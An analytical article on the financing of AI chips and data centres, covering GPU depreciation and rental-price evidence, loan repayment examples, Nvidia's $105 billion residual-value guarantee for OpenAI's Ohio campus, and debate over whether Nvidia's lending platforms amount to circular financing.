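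The operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, use their chips heavily for five or six years and then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, modelled shorter chip lives of three to seven years, because failure rates and obsolescence suggested that chips last less time than companies assume in their accounts.

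Cloud companies have usually retired chips for reasons other than failure. Google's cloud business closed its last P100 service in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft had already retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Nvidia had some influence on how long the V100 stayed in use, since in August 2025 it dropped support for the chip's design from a new version of CUDA, its programming software. Nvidia argues that CUDA updates make installed chips more productive over time, which is true as long as Nvidia keeps issuing them.

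These records cover older chips. The platforms would mostly buy newer systems that pack dozens of chips into one liquid-cooled rack, and nobody has run those for five years.

### When a working chip cannot repay its loan

Zeoli put the late-2023 cost of one H100, with its share of the server, network and storage, at $40,000. If the owner borrows 80% of that on the terms of the earlier $10 billion example (7% interest and equal payments over five years), it owes lenders about $7,800 a year. This example also uses Zeoli's assumptions that customers rent the chip for 70% of the year, or 6,132 hours, and that power and space cost $0.40 for each of those hours.

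| Rent per hour | Yearly income after running costs | Left after loan payment |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | $14,300 | $6,500 |
| $1.70 | $8,000 | $200 |
| $1.25 | $5,200 | −$2,600 |
| $0.75 | $2,100 | −$5,700 |

The first two rents are market rates from October 2026 and October 2025. At $1.25 an hour, the chip earns three times its running costs, so the owner would keep it switched on, but what is left after those costs covers only two thirds of the loan payment. The owner needs $1.67 an hour to pay the lenders in full. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that banks assessing AI clouds want income of at least 1.3 times debt payments, which here would require a rent of about $2.05 an hour.

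An offtake contract at a fixed rent shields lenders from these swings, but only while it lasts and the customer keeps paying.

### What the chips have earned

Nvidia's evidence that its chips hold their value is mostly rental prices. In its August post, Nvidia wrote that the price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It put the median on-demand rate, which customers pay without a long commitment, at roughly $2.00 in October and $2.70 in June. For the newer B200, it gave a range of $5.30 to $7.05.

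Nvidia named no sources, but the one-year figures match those in SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 AI clouds, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also sells the full data, helps AI labs find chips to rent and advises lenders, so it benefits when this market grows. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* quotes Chinese sources who described a smaller increase than SemiAnalysis's 38%.

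Nvidia's comparison starts in October 2025, the lowest point in SemiAnalysis's one-year series, which makes the rise look largest. The longer record below draws on figures collected by Zeoli and by IntuitionLabs, and on EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Hourly rental |
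| Late 2023 | $6.62 | SemiAnalysis composite |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | SemiAnalysis composite |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | SemiAnalysis composite |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | SemiAnalysis composite |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot index |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals from AI clouds |

A composite of short-term and contract rents fell 57% between late 2023 and February 2026, even though rents had begun to recover by then. It's hard to say whether they kept rising after the spring, because the later figures come from different measures. In mid-October the median advertised rate was $3.53, almost 30% above what customers paid in completed rentals. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents rose again in the last week of November.

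Prices for the B200 vary even more. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows $3.68 an hour for April 2026, well below Nvidia's range. SemiAnalysis also reports that customers were competing at about that time to pay $14 for spare B200 capacity at Amazon. EconoTimes gave an "implied" price of $9.52 on 28 November. A lender could therefore value the same chip very differently depending on which series it chose.

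The A100 has the longest history of the three. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and by September 2026 the rate was between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall that Zeoli calculates at about 18% a year. Even the lower rate is two and a half times the running cost, which supports Nvidia's statement that six-year-old A100s are still in commercial use, but they earn much less than they did in 2020. If H100 rents fell at the same pace from $2.74, they would drop below the $1.67 needed in the loan example after about two and a half years.

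Long-term prices suggest that the market expects something similar for newer chips. Nishball and colleagues modelled one-year rents for the GB300, a Blackwell chip, starting at $6.75 an hour. At the time, a customer could fix a price of about $4.00 an hour for six years. For a series of one-year contracts to bring in the same total as one six-year contract, one-year rents would have to fall by roughly 22% a year. Some of the gap may be a discount for committing early, in which case the expected fall is smaller.

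Early buyers of the H100 did well despite the decline. By Zeoli's figures, a chip bought in late 2023 and rented at spot rates earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues more generally that new data centres recover their cost within a few quarters, so a short economic life need not matter much. But a chip that cost $40,000 and rented for $2.35 an hour from the start would take about 40 months to pay for itself.

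### How newer chips affect older ones

The main reason to expect rents to fall is that Nvidia releases something better almost every year. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* lists new chip designs in 2020, 2022 and 2024, with another expected in 2026, and Nvidia sells improved versions in between, such as the B300. Bizety argued that demand moves to newer chips by the time a chip is three or four years old.

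Estimates of how much better the new chips are vary widely. SemiAnalysis wrote that Blackwell chips can produce 30 times more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per second on frontier models than chips from the H100's generation did a year earlier. Part of that gain comes from a year of software improvements, some of which would also help the older chips.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found a much smaller difference when it ran one mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on single chips and estimated the dollar value of the work done per unit of energy. After costs, the B200 produced $536 of value per megajoule, about a third more than the H100's $402, but the margins of error overlapped. The H200, an upgraded H100, did no better than the original. An owner could therefore keep older chips busy with smaller models for years and use the newest systems for the work that pays most.

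Power accounts for only about $0.05 of the A100's $0.40 hourly running cost, so more efficient new chips don't make old ones unprofitable to run. But an owner with a fixed supply of power may earn more by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work on the same supply. Owners could therefore retire chips that still cover their costs, and lenders would want the loan repaid before that happened.

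### Burry and the depreciation dispute

The strongest disagreement over how fast AI chips lose value has been about company accounts. A company that owns a $40,000 chip deducts $6,667 a year from its profits if it assumes a six-year life, and $13,333 if it assumes three.

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the largest cloud companies of overstating how long their equipment lasts. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) confirms that companies that once commonly depreciated servers over three or four years now use five or six.

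| Company | Assumed life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five years for some, six for others | Cut from six for some in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised in January 2025 |
| Microsoft and Alphabet | Six years | None reported in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | None reported in 2025 |
| Nebius | Four years | None reported in 2025 |
| Scaleway | Three years | None reported in 2025 |

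Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of its equipment in the same month that Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon cited the faster pace of AI development and expected the change to reduce 2025 operating income by about $700 million, according to ARPU. It also recorded a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta expected its change to cut 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion. Hudson Labs estimated the resulting increase in Meta's net income at $2.59 billion, or a dollar a share.

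Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25. The change does not apply to chips. It reclassifies some leases and lowers one capital-spending figure from $190 billion to $175 billion, although Microsoft will spend the same amount.

Cooper doesn't think the different estimates amount to misconduct. Under accounting rules, useful life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different plans can properly choose different useful lives. A company that sells its servers after three years would also subtract the expected sale price before spreading the cost, which narrows the difference in annual depreciation. If a company's estimate proves too long, it must later record a loss or a higher depreciation charge.

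Other replies rely on evidence that old chips stay useful. SiliconANGLE (2025) argued that AI chips would follow the pattern of ordinary servers, which Amazon had found could keep earning money for more than three years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026) objected in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips still working doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough.

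Zeoli criticizes companies for depreciating a chip by the same amount every year when it earns most of its money early. This criticism applies even if six years is the correct useful life. In his example, depreciation on an H100 equals 21% of the chip's cash income in the first year and 56% in the sixth. In a fleet that grows by half each year, about 61% of the chips are no more than two years old, and depreciation equals 31% of the fleet's cash income. If the fleet stopped growing, that share would rise to 40% and reported margins would fall by about nine percentage points, even if no chips failed.

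Burry's accusation matters more to shareholders than to lenders with a claim on specific chips. A wrong estimate of the chips' accounting life changes reported profit but not the rent paid for them, and lenders can set their own repayment schedule. The dispute would affect these lenders mainly if weaker profits made the cloud companies cut their spending, because those companies' contracts support much of the debt.

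### Why a shortage says little about a glut

According to SemiAnalysis, H100 rents rose in 2025, though most observers had expected them to fall steeply once Blackwell chips arrived. Demand from AI agents and from image and video generation grew faster than supply. A sharp rise in memory prices also made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed their orders. AI labs couldn't get enough new chips, so they renewed contracts on old ones, some at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

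When new chips are scarce, customers rent an H100 because nothing better is available. If new chips were plentiful, they would choose whichever chip did their work most cheaply, and older chips would probably lose business first. Nvidia's series from October 2025 to June 2026 includes no period of plentiful supply. The period when prices fell from over $8 to $1.70 comes closer, but demand for AI was growing quickly even then.

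Rents could fall a long way in a glut. Once an owner has bought a chip, any rent above the running cost is better than none. Competing owners could therefore push the price of an H100 towards $0.40 an hour, far below the $1.67 needed to repay the loan in the example. If they did, many of their loans would go unpaid.

Published prices might also understate how much rental income chip owners have lost. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips usually leave their prices alone and let the number of rented chips rise or fall. If the H100 in the example were rented for half the year instead of 70%, its owner would need at least $2.18 an hour to repay the loan and could default even if a price index held steady at $2.

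### Selling used chips

Lenders who can't find a new tenant would have to sell. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building AI systems from discarded hardware, collected second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Launch price | Used price, March 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 16GB (May 2018) | $10,000 | $60 | 99.4% |
| A100 40GB (May 2020) | $12,000 | $1,900 | 84.2% |

The researchers fitted a curve, P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β), to each set of prices, where P₀ is the launch price and t is the time since launch. τ sets how long the decline takes, and β sets whether the rate of decline rises or falls over time. They found that the rate rises as chips age. An average yearly rate, about 27% for the A100, would therefore overstate the early losses and understate the later ones.

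A used A100 sells for about half of what it could earn in a year. Rented at $1.02 an hour for 70% of the year, it would bring in about $3,800 after running costs. Some of the difference pays for the server and network that a bare card lacks, and a buyer would also have to find customers and a site. Rajgopal distinguishes a chip's value in use from its exit value, which is what a buyer would pay today, and notes that the market for used AI chips is thin. Lenders would usually recover much more by keeping a data centre running under a new operator than by selling its contents.

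Nobody has had to sell AI chips on the scale these platforms would require. Foxconn's estimate implies a price of $9.1 million a rack, so $10 billion would buy about 1,100 racks. Each rack needs a building with enough power and cooling, so a small laboratory could not use one. Most of the companies that could are already buying from Nvidia. If those companies had stopped buying new equipment, they would have little reason to buy used equipment except at a very low price.

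Many chips could also reach the market at once even if no borrower defaults. *DumpsterCluster* cites shipments of more than 3 million Nvidia data-centre chips in 2023, and any supplied that year on five-year contracts will become available around 2028. Nishball and colleagues found that lenders have no good reference for what chips will be worth by then, and no active derivatives market where they could insure against a fall in value.

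## Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centres

On 17 August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for nine data centres in Pike County, Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, a SoftBank company that builds data centres and power plants. It would lease the site to OpenAI only with Nvidia's backing, even though buildings are easier to lend against than the chips inside them because they last longer.

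### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In June, two months before Nvidia announced its plan with the six finance firms, The Information reported that OpenAI was close to leasing a campus in southern Ohio that would cost at least $500 billion to build and equip. Its sources expected Nvidia to guarantee both OpenAI's lease and the developer's financing, according to Network World's *OpenAI weighs Nvidia-backed lease for 10 GW Ohio data center campus* (2026).

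The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 July that Nvidia might guarantee roughly $250 billion of financing and was separately discussing a deal to finance up to $350 billion of chips for the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee*. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the $250 billion would have covered OpenAI's lease and some construction costs but not the chips.

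Investors reacted badly, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% the next morning, as Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported. An investor quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* said the July reports had also more than doubled the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years, from 0.40% of the insured amount to 0.82%, which is still low.

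By 14 August the Journal was reporting a guarantee of less than $120 billion, covering only the first part of the site, after investors raised concerns about the risk. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) traces these changes. Nvidia disclosed the final agreements to the US securities regulator on 17 August, and Dina reported that it signed them the same day. The guarantees came a week after the six memorandums were announced and, unlike the memorandums, are binding.

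Most of the reduction came from covering less of the site. The July figure seems to have applied to the whole campus, which is designed to supply 8 gigawatts to computing equipment, while the August guarantees apply to 4.25 gigawatts. The sum per gigawatt fell only from about $31 billion to $25 billion. Nvidia also has an option to back roughly 3.8 gigawatts more. At the same rate, that would bring the total to just under $200 billion.

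### When Nvidia would have to pay

Nvidia attached a form of the contract to its August quarterly report, with many of the numbers and some whole clauses redacted. According to one of the visible clauses, SB Energy agreed to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee.

Each guarantee takes effect when the lease on its building begins. Nvidia expects the first of the nine phases in its 2029 financial year, which starts at the end of January 2028, and the rest by 2030. Nvidia owes nothing for a building's lost value until the building is ready for service, so SB Energy and its lenders carry most of the risk of delays and cost overruns.

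After that, Nvidia could have to pay if OpenAI's tenant company becomes insolvent, or misses payments and does not catch up in the time allowed. SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. Nvidia can then take over the lease, find another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can put off this decision for up to a year if it pays certain costs in the meantime.

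If a new tenant or buyer brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference. SB Energy has to pursue other sources of money at the same time, including insurance and the tenant's parent company, which has guaranteed the whole lease. Whatever it collects lowers the maximum Nvidia can owe.

OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays. State of AI described this as a loop, because OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. The promise is probably worth a little more than that suggests, since a company that misses payments may recover later, and a bankrupt one may still repay part of its debts. But Nvidia has agreed that its claims on OpenAI will rank behind SB Energy's, and warned in its filing that it might not recover its money "promptly or in full".

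The guarantees last for the length of each lease, up to 20 years. They end sooner if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating or provides a guarantee from a bank with a good enough rating. State of AI called the arrangement a substitute credit rating, which fairly describes how it would work for SB Energy's lenders. The lenders would have reason to care how high the required rating is, but Nvidia redacted it. The published text has no provision for restoring the guarantee if OpenAI earns that rating and later loses it, which is a risk with a young company over 20 years.

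In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Nvidia estimated in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that each generation of equipment there could bring it $150–200 billion in revenue, and it expected several generations over 20 years. At its recent gross margin of 75%, one generation would leave at least $112 billion after production costs, slightly more than the guarantee's cap. As with the platforms, that profit is a benefit of the guarantee only if Nvidia could not have sold the same chips to someone else.

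### Is it a guarantee of the rent or the buildings?

Press reports contradicted each other on what Nvidia's guarantee covers. State of AI's headline said Nvidia was guaranteeing OpenAI's rent, while Dina read the guarantee as backing only the buildings' value. Nvidia's own descriptions also vary. The contract's title mentions only residual value, the quarterly report describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments", and Nvidia's August post mentions both.

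The contract combines the two. A tenant's default triggers it, as with a rent guarantee, but the main payment depends on what the building can still earn or sell for.

| What happens | Simple residual-value support | Simple rent guarantee | Nvidia's Ohio guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays for 20 years and the buildings end up worth little | Pays the shortfall | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
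| OpenAI defaults and a new tenant soon pays as much | Pays nothing | Pays the rent missed in between | Pays some costs in between at most |
| OpenAI defaults and the site brings in too little | Pays only if the value is low on the agreed date | Pays the missing rent | Pays the shortfall below the guaranteed value |

The contract protects SB Energy's lenders if OpenAI fails, though Dina's description could lead a reader to doubt this. It protects them less completely than a promise to pay every missed bill would. The guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs as well as buildings, which may be why the cap is so high. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, put land, power and shell at $15–17 billion per gigawatt, which comes to $64–72 billion for 4.25 gigawatts. SB Energy and SoftBank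 also plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation for the full campus and spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid, according to Nvidia (2026).

Another gap is that the guarantee ends if OpenAI terminates the lease in a way the lease allows. At Hyperion, by contrast, Meta must pay if it leaves. Without seeing the lease, outsiders can't tell how easily OpenAI could leave.

### How the exposure would rise and fall

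Nvidia's exposure grows as buildings open and shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. The actual schedule is confidential, so the table below assumes that the $105 billion is split equally between nine buildings, that three of them open at the end of each year from 2028 to 2030, and that each guarantee falls by a twentieth of its original amount every year. The last two columns show what Nvidia would pay if OpenAI defaulted on every lease at that point and the site then brought in 70% or 30% of its guaranteed value.

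| End of year | Guaranteed value | Nvidia pays if the site recovers 70% | Nvidia pays if the site recovers 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $10.5 billion | $24.5 billion |
| 2029 | $68 billion | $20 billion | $48 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| 2035 | $74 billion | $22 billion | $51 billion |
| 2040 | $47 billion | $14 billion | $33 billion |
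| 2045 | $21 billion | $6 billion | $15 billion |
| 2050 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On this schedule, Nvidia's exposure peaks just below $105 billion, because the first guarantees start to shrink before the last buildings open. Nvidia would lose the full $105 billion only if every building were open with its guarantee still at its maximum, OpenAI defaulted on all of them, and nobody wanted the site at any price.

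If OpenAI had a 20% chance of defaulting at the end of 2030, and the site would then recover 70% of its guaranteed value, Nvidia's expected loss would be about $6 billion. If the site recovered only 30%, the expected loss would be $14 billion. These probabilities are invented, and Nvidia has not published its own.

The recovery rate is especially hard to estimate. State of AI pointed out that no AI campus of this size has ever needed a new tenant, and that OpenAI would probably default when demand for compute was weak. The promise to use Nvidia's systems could also deter companies that prefer their own chips, such as Google. However, if OpenAI failed because a rival had taken its customers, that rival would need somewhere to run its models. New generating plants might also raise the recovery rate if they could sell electricity to other users.

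Nvidia could spend more than the cap, which only limits what SB Energy can claim. If Nvidia took over the leases, it would owe rent as a tenant. The contract also allows some payments on top of the limit for an individual building, but Nvidia redacted their description.

### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's revenue and losses have grown very quickly. inter.capital's *We're All Nvidia Analysts Now* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $27 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same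 as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly.

The $110 billion investment that OpenAI announced in February would cover about two and a half years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so it would have to replace that money by selling more shares or borrowing at high interest rates.

Nvidia has not disclosed the rent in Ohio, but it can be roughly estimated using Epoch AI's figure of 13 cents a year for each dollar spent on a building. The rent for 4.25 gigawatts would be about $8 billion a year based on Huang's cost for land, power and shell, or about $14 billion based on the full $105 billion. OpenAI would pay only $1.6–2.6 billion a year for the first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, or 3–5% of its current annualised revenue.

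The chips would cost OpenAI much more than the rent. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of computing equipment at 24 cents per dollar of its purchase price, so $150–200 billion of Nvidia's systems would cost $36–48 billion a year. With rent, the first 4.25 gigawatts would cost $44–62 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI's current annual revenue. Ohio is only part of the company's plans. Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute through 2030, which would come to $125–175 billion a year at the same cost per gigawatt.

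OpenAI therefore could not pay for these commitments from its present business. It has until 2030 to increase its revenue enough to cover them. It would do so easily if revenue kept tripling every year, but would fall far short if growth stayed near the reported rate of October and November. A landlord offering a 20-year lease would want protection against that risk.

### How this differs from the platforms

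The Ohio guarantees already commit Nvidia to supporting one tenant, and SB Energy can rely on them once the buildings are ready. They cover the site and its power, but not the computing equipment. The platforms would finance compute for customers that the six firms choose, and Nvidia's support would be optional.

SB Energy still has to raise the money. Rooprai and Bautzer reported for Reuters in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that the financing was not yet settled in August. Their sources expected SoftBank to invest, perhaps alongside a stock-market listing of SB Energy, followed by project loans and possibly bonds. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI is also an investor. Nvidia has stakes in both SB Energy, the landlord, and OpenAI, the tenant, and could lose on both if OpenAI fails.

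Both kinds of support could apply to the same site. SB Energy would own the buildings, and a platform could buy the chips inside them and lease the chips to OpenAI. The August agreements left out the $350 billion chip financing reported in July, so the equipment still has to be paid for. The first generation of equipment alone would cost $150–200 billion, or 30–40% of the $500 billion that Nvidia and the six firms hope to raise through the platforms. Neither Nvidia nor the six firms linked the platforms to Ohio when they announced the deals, though Goldman Sachs, one of the six, advised SB Energy.

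If Nvidia gave such a platform the maximum residual-value support, 25% of the equipment's price, it could owe $38–50 billion on top of the $105 billion. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could have to pay on both, although the equipment support might not fall due until years later.

The landlord and the chip owner might also want different things after a default. SB Energy would look for any tenant that could pay the rent, while the platform would need either a tenant that also wanted its used chips or time to move them. The Ohio contract already addresses a similar problem for equipment that Nvidia owns, because SB Energy gives up any claim on it and lets Nvidia enter the site to repossess or sell it. That clause allows for Nvidia owning some of the equipment in Ohio, though Nvidia has not announced any plan to do so. A platform's lenders would need the same rights before they could count on the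 chips as collateral.

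## Does the plan answer the charge of circular financing?

For almost a year before Nvidia announced its plan, critics had accused the company of circular financing, meaning that its own money or credit returned to it as revenue. If Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab and the lab spends the cash on Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue although nobody else has put in any money. Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned such deals. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

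NVIDIA raised the question of circular financing in its August post and said the plan "is designed to address that concern". Outside investors would supply the capital and judge each project's customer, demand, cash flow and residual value for themselves.

### Four questions in one

The charge combines four questions: whose cash pays for the chips, who loses if the customer fails, whether the sale would have happened without the seller's help, and whether the final users pay enough to cover the cost. The table uses them to compare three ways of supplying a lab with $10 billion of equipment. The platform deals use the terms of the earlier example, with $2 billion of equity, $8 billion of debt and, in the last column, Nvidia's promise to pay the difference if the equipment's value falls below $2.5 billion.

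| Question | Nvidia buys $10 billion of the lab's shares | Platform without Nvidia's support | Platform with Nvidia's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cash pays for the chips? | Nvidia's | Outside investors' | Outside investors' |
| Who loses if the lab fails? | Nvidia, up to $10 billion | The platform's owners and lenders | Its owners and lenders, and Nvidia up to $2.5 billion |
| Would the sale have happened without Nvidia's help? | Perhaps not | More likely, since lenders accepted the lab without a promise from Nvidia | Unclear |
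| Do final users pay enough? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the direct deal, the cash Nvidia invests in the lab comes back as payment for equipment. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of 75%, that equipment costs about $2.5 billion to make, so if the lab fails, Nvidia has in effect swapped $2.5 billion of goods for worthless shares. It would still report $10 billion of revenue and would record the loss on the shares separately, as an investment loss, so the business would look healthy to anyone who followed only its sales. Real deals have been less extreme. Under the 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia would have invested roughly a quarter of what it earned from the equipment.

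Suppose instead that a platform owns the equipment, the lab fails after two years and the equipment sells for only $1 billion. Without Nvidia's support, the platform still owes $5.1 billion, so its lenders lose $4.1 billion and Nvidia loses nothing. With support, the platform owes $6.0 billion because it has repaid its debt more slowly. If the agreement lets lenders claim as soon as the lab defaults, Nvidia would pay $1.5 billion and the lenders would lose the other $3.5 billion. If the equipment sold for $3 billion, Nvidia would pay nothing even with support. On these terms, outside investors therefore carry most of the risk even in a supported deal.

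It is harder to tell whether Nvidia's help created the sale. The help might lower the cost of a purchase the customer would have made anyway, or win the order from a rival chip maker. In either case, it adds little to total demand for compute. It inflates demand only if the customer would otherwise have bought nothing because no one else would fund the purchase.

Nvidia currently has buyers waiting. An article reposted by Webull put its revenue for the year to April 2026 at $253 billion, up 71%, and said the plan was not a response to weak demand. But some of those buyers may be waiting only because Nvidia invested in them or backed their leases. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, compares Nvidia with Apple in the iPhone's early years, when sales depended on how many phones Apple could make. Birchtree's *NVIDIA is doing the iPhone thing* quotes his conclusion that "we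 won't know what demand truly is until supply is abundant".

The final users are the people and businesses that pay for AI services out of their own income. AI clouds and labs are only intermediaries. Axios likened the plan to GMAC, the General Motors lending arm that helped people buy its cars. Few people would call an ordinary car loan circular, because the driver repays it from wages. OpenAI's customers, however, do not yet cover its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, users paid about 48 cents of each dollar OpenAI spent, and investors had to supply the rest. A lab can therefore pay its rent on time for years without enough income from users. The figure doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each answer it sells, because some of the spending goes on developing future models.

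### Outside lenders as the answer

Two bank analysts largely accepted Nvidia's reply. Roytburg reported that Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thought the plan eased concerns about circular financing, because outsiders would provide most of the capital and Nvidia would have only a limited role. Vivek Arya of Bank of America mostly agreed, and added that Nvidia's chips are unusually easy to finance because they can move between operators and software updates can lengthen their useful lives.

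Moore's argument holds for the cash and for most of the losses. It doesn't settle whether the sale depended on Nvidia's help or whether users will pay enough, and a deal funded entirely by outsiders can still be a bad one. Arya's point concerns how much lenders could recover after a default. That depends on rents and resale prices in a weak market, and there is little evidence about either. Morgan Stanley also has business in this field, having arranged a $917 million loan secured on Nvidia chips for the AI cloud Lambda, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout*.

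An analyst at the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown told Trustnet that outside scrutiny should offer some reassurance that companies aren't building data centres simply to create demand for Nvidia. The Next Web added that the underwriting has to be real, and there are a few reasons to doubt that it always will be.

SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* found that most banks understood only the basics of what AI systems cost to run and where final demand comes from, and that they still "hide behind the shield of an investment grade offtake or backstop". A lender that relies on Nvidia's backstop, or on a customer like Meta, has less need to ask whether anyone will use the chips.

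The finance firms also depend on Nvidia for equipment. According to Axios, each will assess deals case by case and then send Nvidia a request for an allocation. A firm that often turned down customers Nvidia favoured might worry that Nvidia would give its requests lower priority, though nobody has reported that happening. Nvidia has also invested alongside two of the six firms, in KKR's Helix and in Brookfield's South Korean project.

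Lenders have shown that they can be demanding, however, both in what they charged for CoreWeave's August loan and in their reported requests for stronger guarantees from Nvidia. These are signs of independent judgement, but they also create a problem for Nvidia's reply. If cautious lenders respond to a weak customer by asking Nvidia for more support, the deal again depends on Nvidia's credit. Nvidia could therefore end up carrying the most risk in the deals that most need an outside opinion.

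Other analysts were unpersuaded. UBS Global Wealth Management wrote that the plan "raises further questions about AI circular financing", according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026). Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities told Axios that the optimistic case assumed infinite demand for AI, and that someone would eventually question it. Michael Burry, who had already criticized the cloud companies' depreciation, compared the plan with the web of private credit and asset-backed securities that preceded the 2008 crisis, according to Webull's *Nvidia’s Financing Platform Will Support the AI Investment Boom*. His complaint is about how finance firms package and sell the debt, and would apply even if Nvidia were not involved.

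The harshest critics believe Nvidia's revenue is largely artificial. Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* describes Nvidia's strategy as a choice between persuading the world's largest companies to spend $100 billion a year each and "artificially inflating its revenues through circular financing". The known figures don't support that claim. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in the leading labs. Even if they had spent all of it on Nvidia's equipment in a single year, it would have paid for about a fifth of the $253 billion of revenue. The largest cloud companies account for around half of Nvidia's data-centre sales and pay with their own cash and borrowing, although some of what they buy serves the same labs. Nvidia's guarantees are harder to allow for, because they can lead to sales even when Nvidia pays nothing upfront.

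### A price cut in another form

Thompson, quoted by Roytburg, called Nvidia's residual-value support "in a certain sense, a price cut". Nvidia would give up some profit to lower its customers' cost of capital. Felix Wang of Hedgeye similarly told Brush and colleagues that the plan made Nvidia's product cheaper "without really cutting GPU prices".

In the earlier example, Nvidia's support lowers the rent that lenders require on $10 billion of equipment from $2.54 billion a year to $1.97 billion. To achieve the same reduction with a discount, Nvidia would have to cut the price to about $7.8 billion and lose $2.2 billion of revenue at once. The promise has an expected cost of only about $390 million in today's money, based on the invented odds used earlier. This comparison overstates the promise's advantage, because the platform's owners would probably ask for more than the lenders' minimum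 rent.

Nvidia also has reason to prefer the promise to a lower list price because supporting selected projects gives the discount only to customers that need it. A lower list price would also benefit Microsoft or Amazon, which can already raise money cheaply. Airlines similarly sell cheap tickets to travellers who book early and charge business passengers the full fare.

Calling the support a price cut makes it sound less circular, because discounts are an ordinary way to win business. But a price cut costs Nvidia a known amount on the day of the sale, while the promise would cost it money years later, if at all, and probably when its own sales are weak. Nvidia's reported revenue would generally reflect an estimate of that cost, but an estimate made in a boom could be much too low.

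Competition is a plausible reason for Nvidia to offer discounts on chips it can't make fast enough. CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald told Axios that Nvidia wanted customers to use its chips and not competitors', and saw the plan as "another competitive moat". Broadcom, one of Nvidia's rivals, had already given an AI lab similar backing through its guarantee for Anthropic's lenders. Broadcom's shares fell after Nvidia's announcement, which fits Muse's reading, although a single day's trading is weak evidence. If he is right, much of Nvidia's support will move orders between suppliers and add little to the total.

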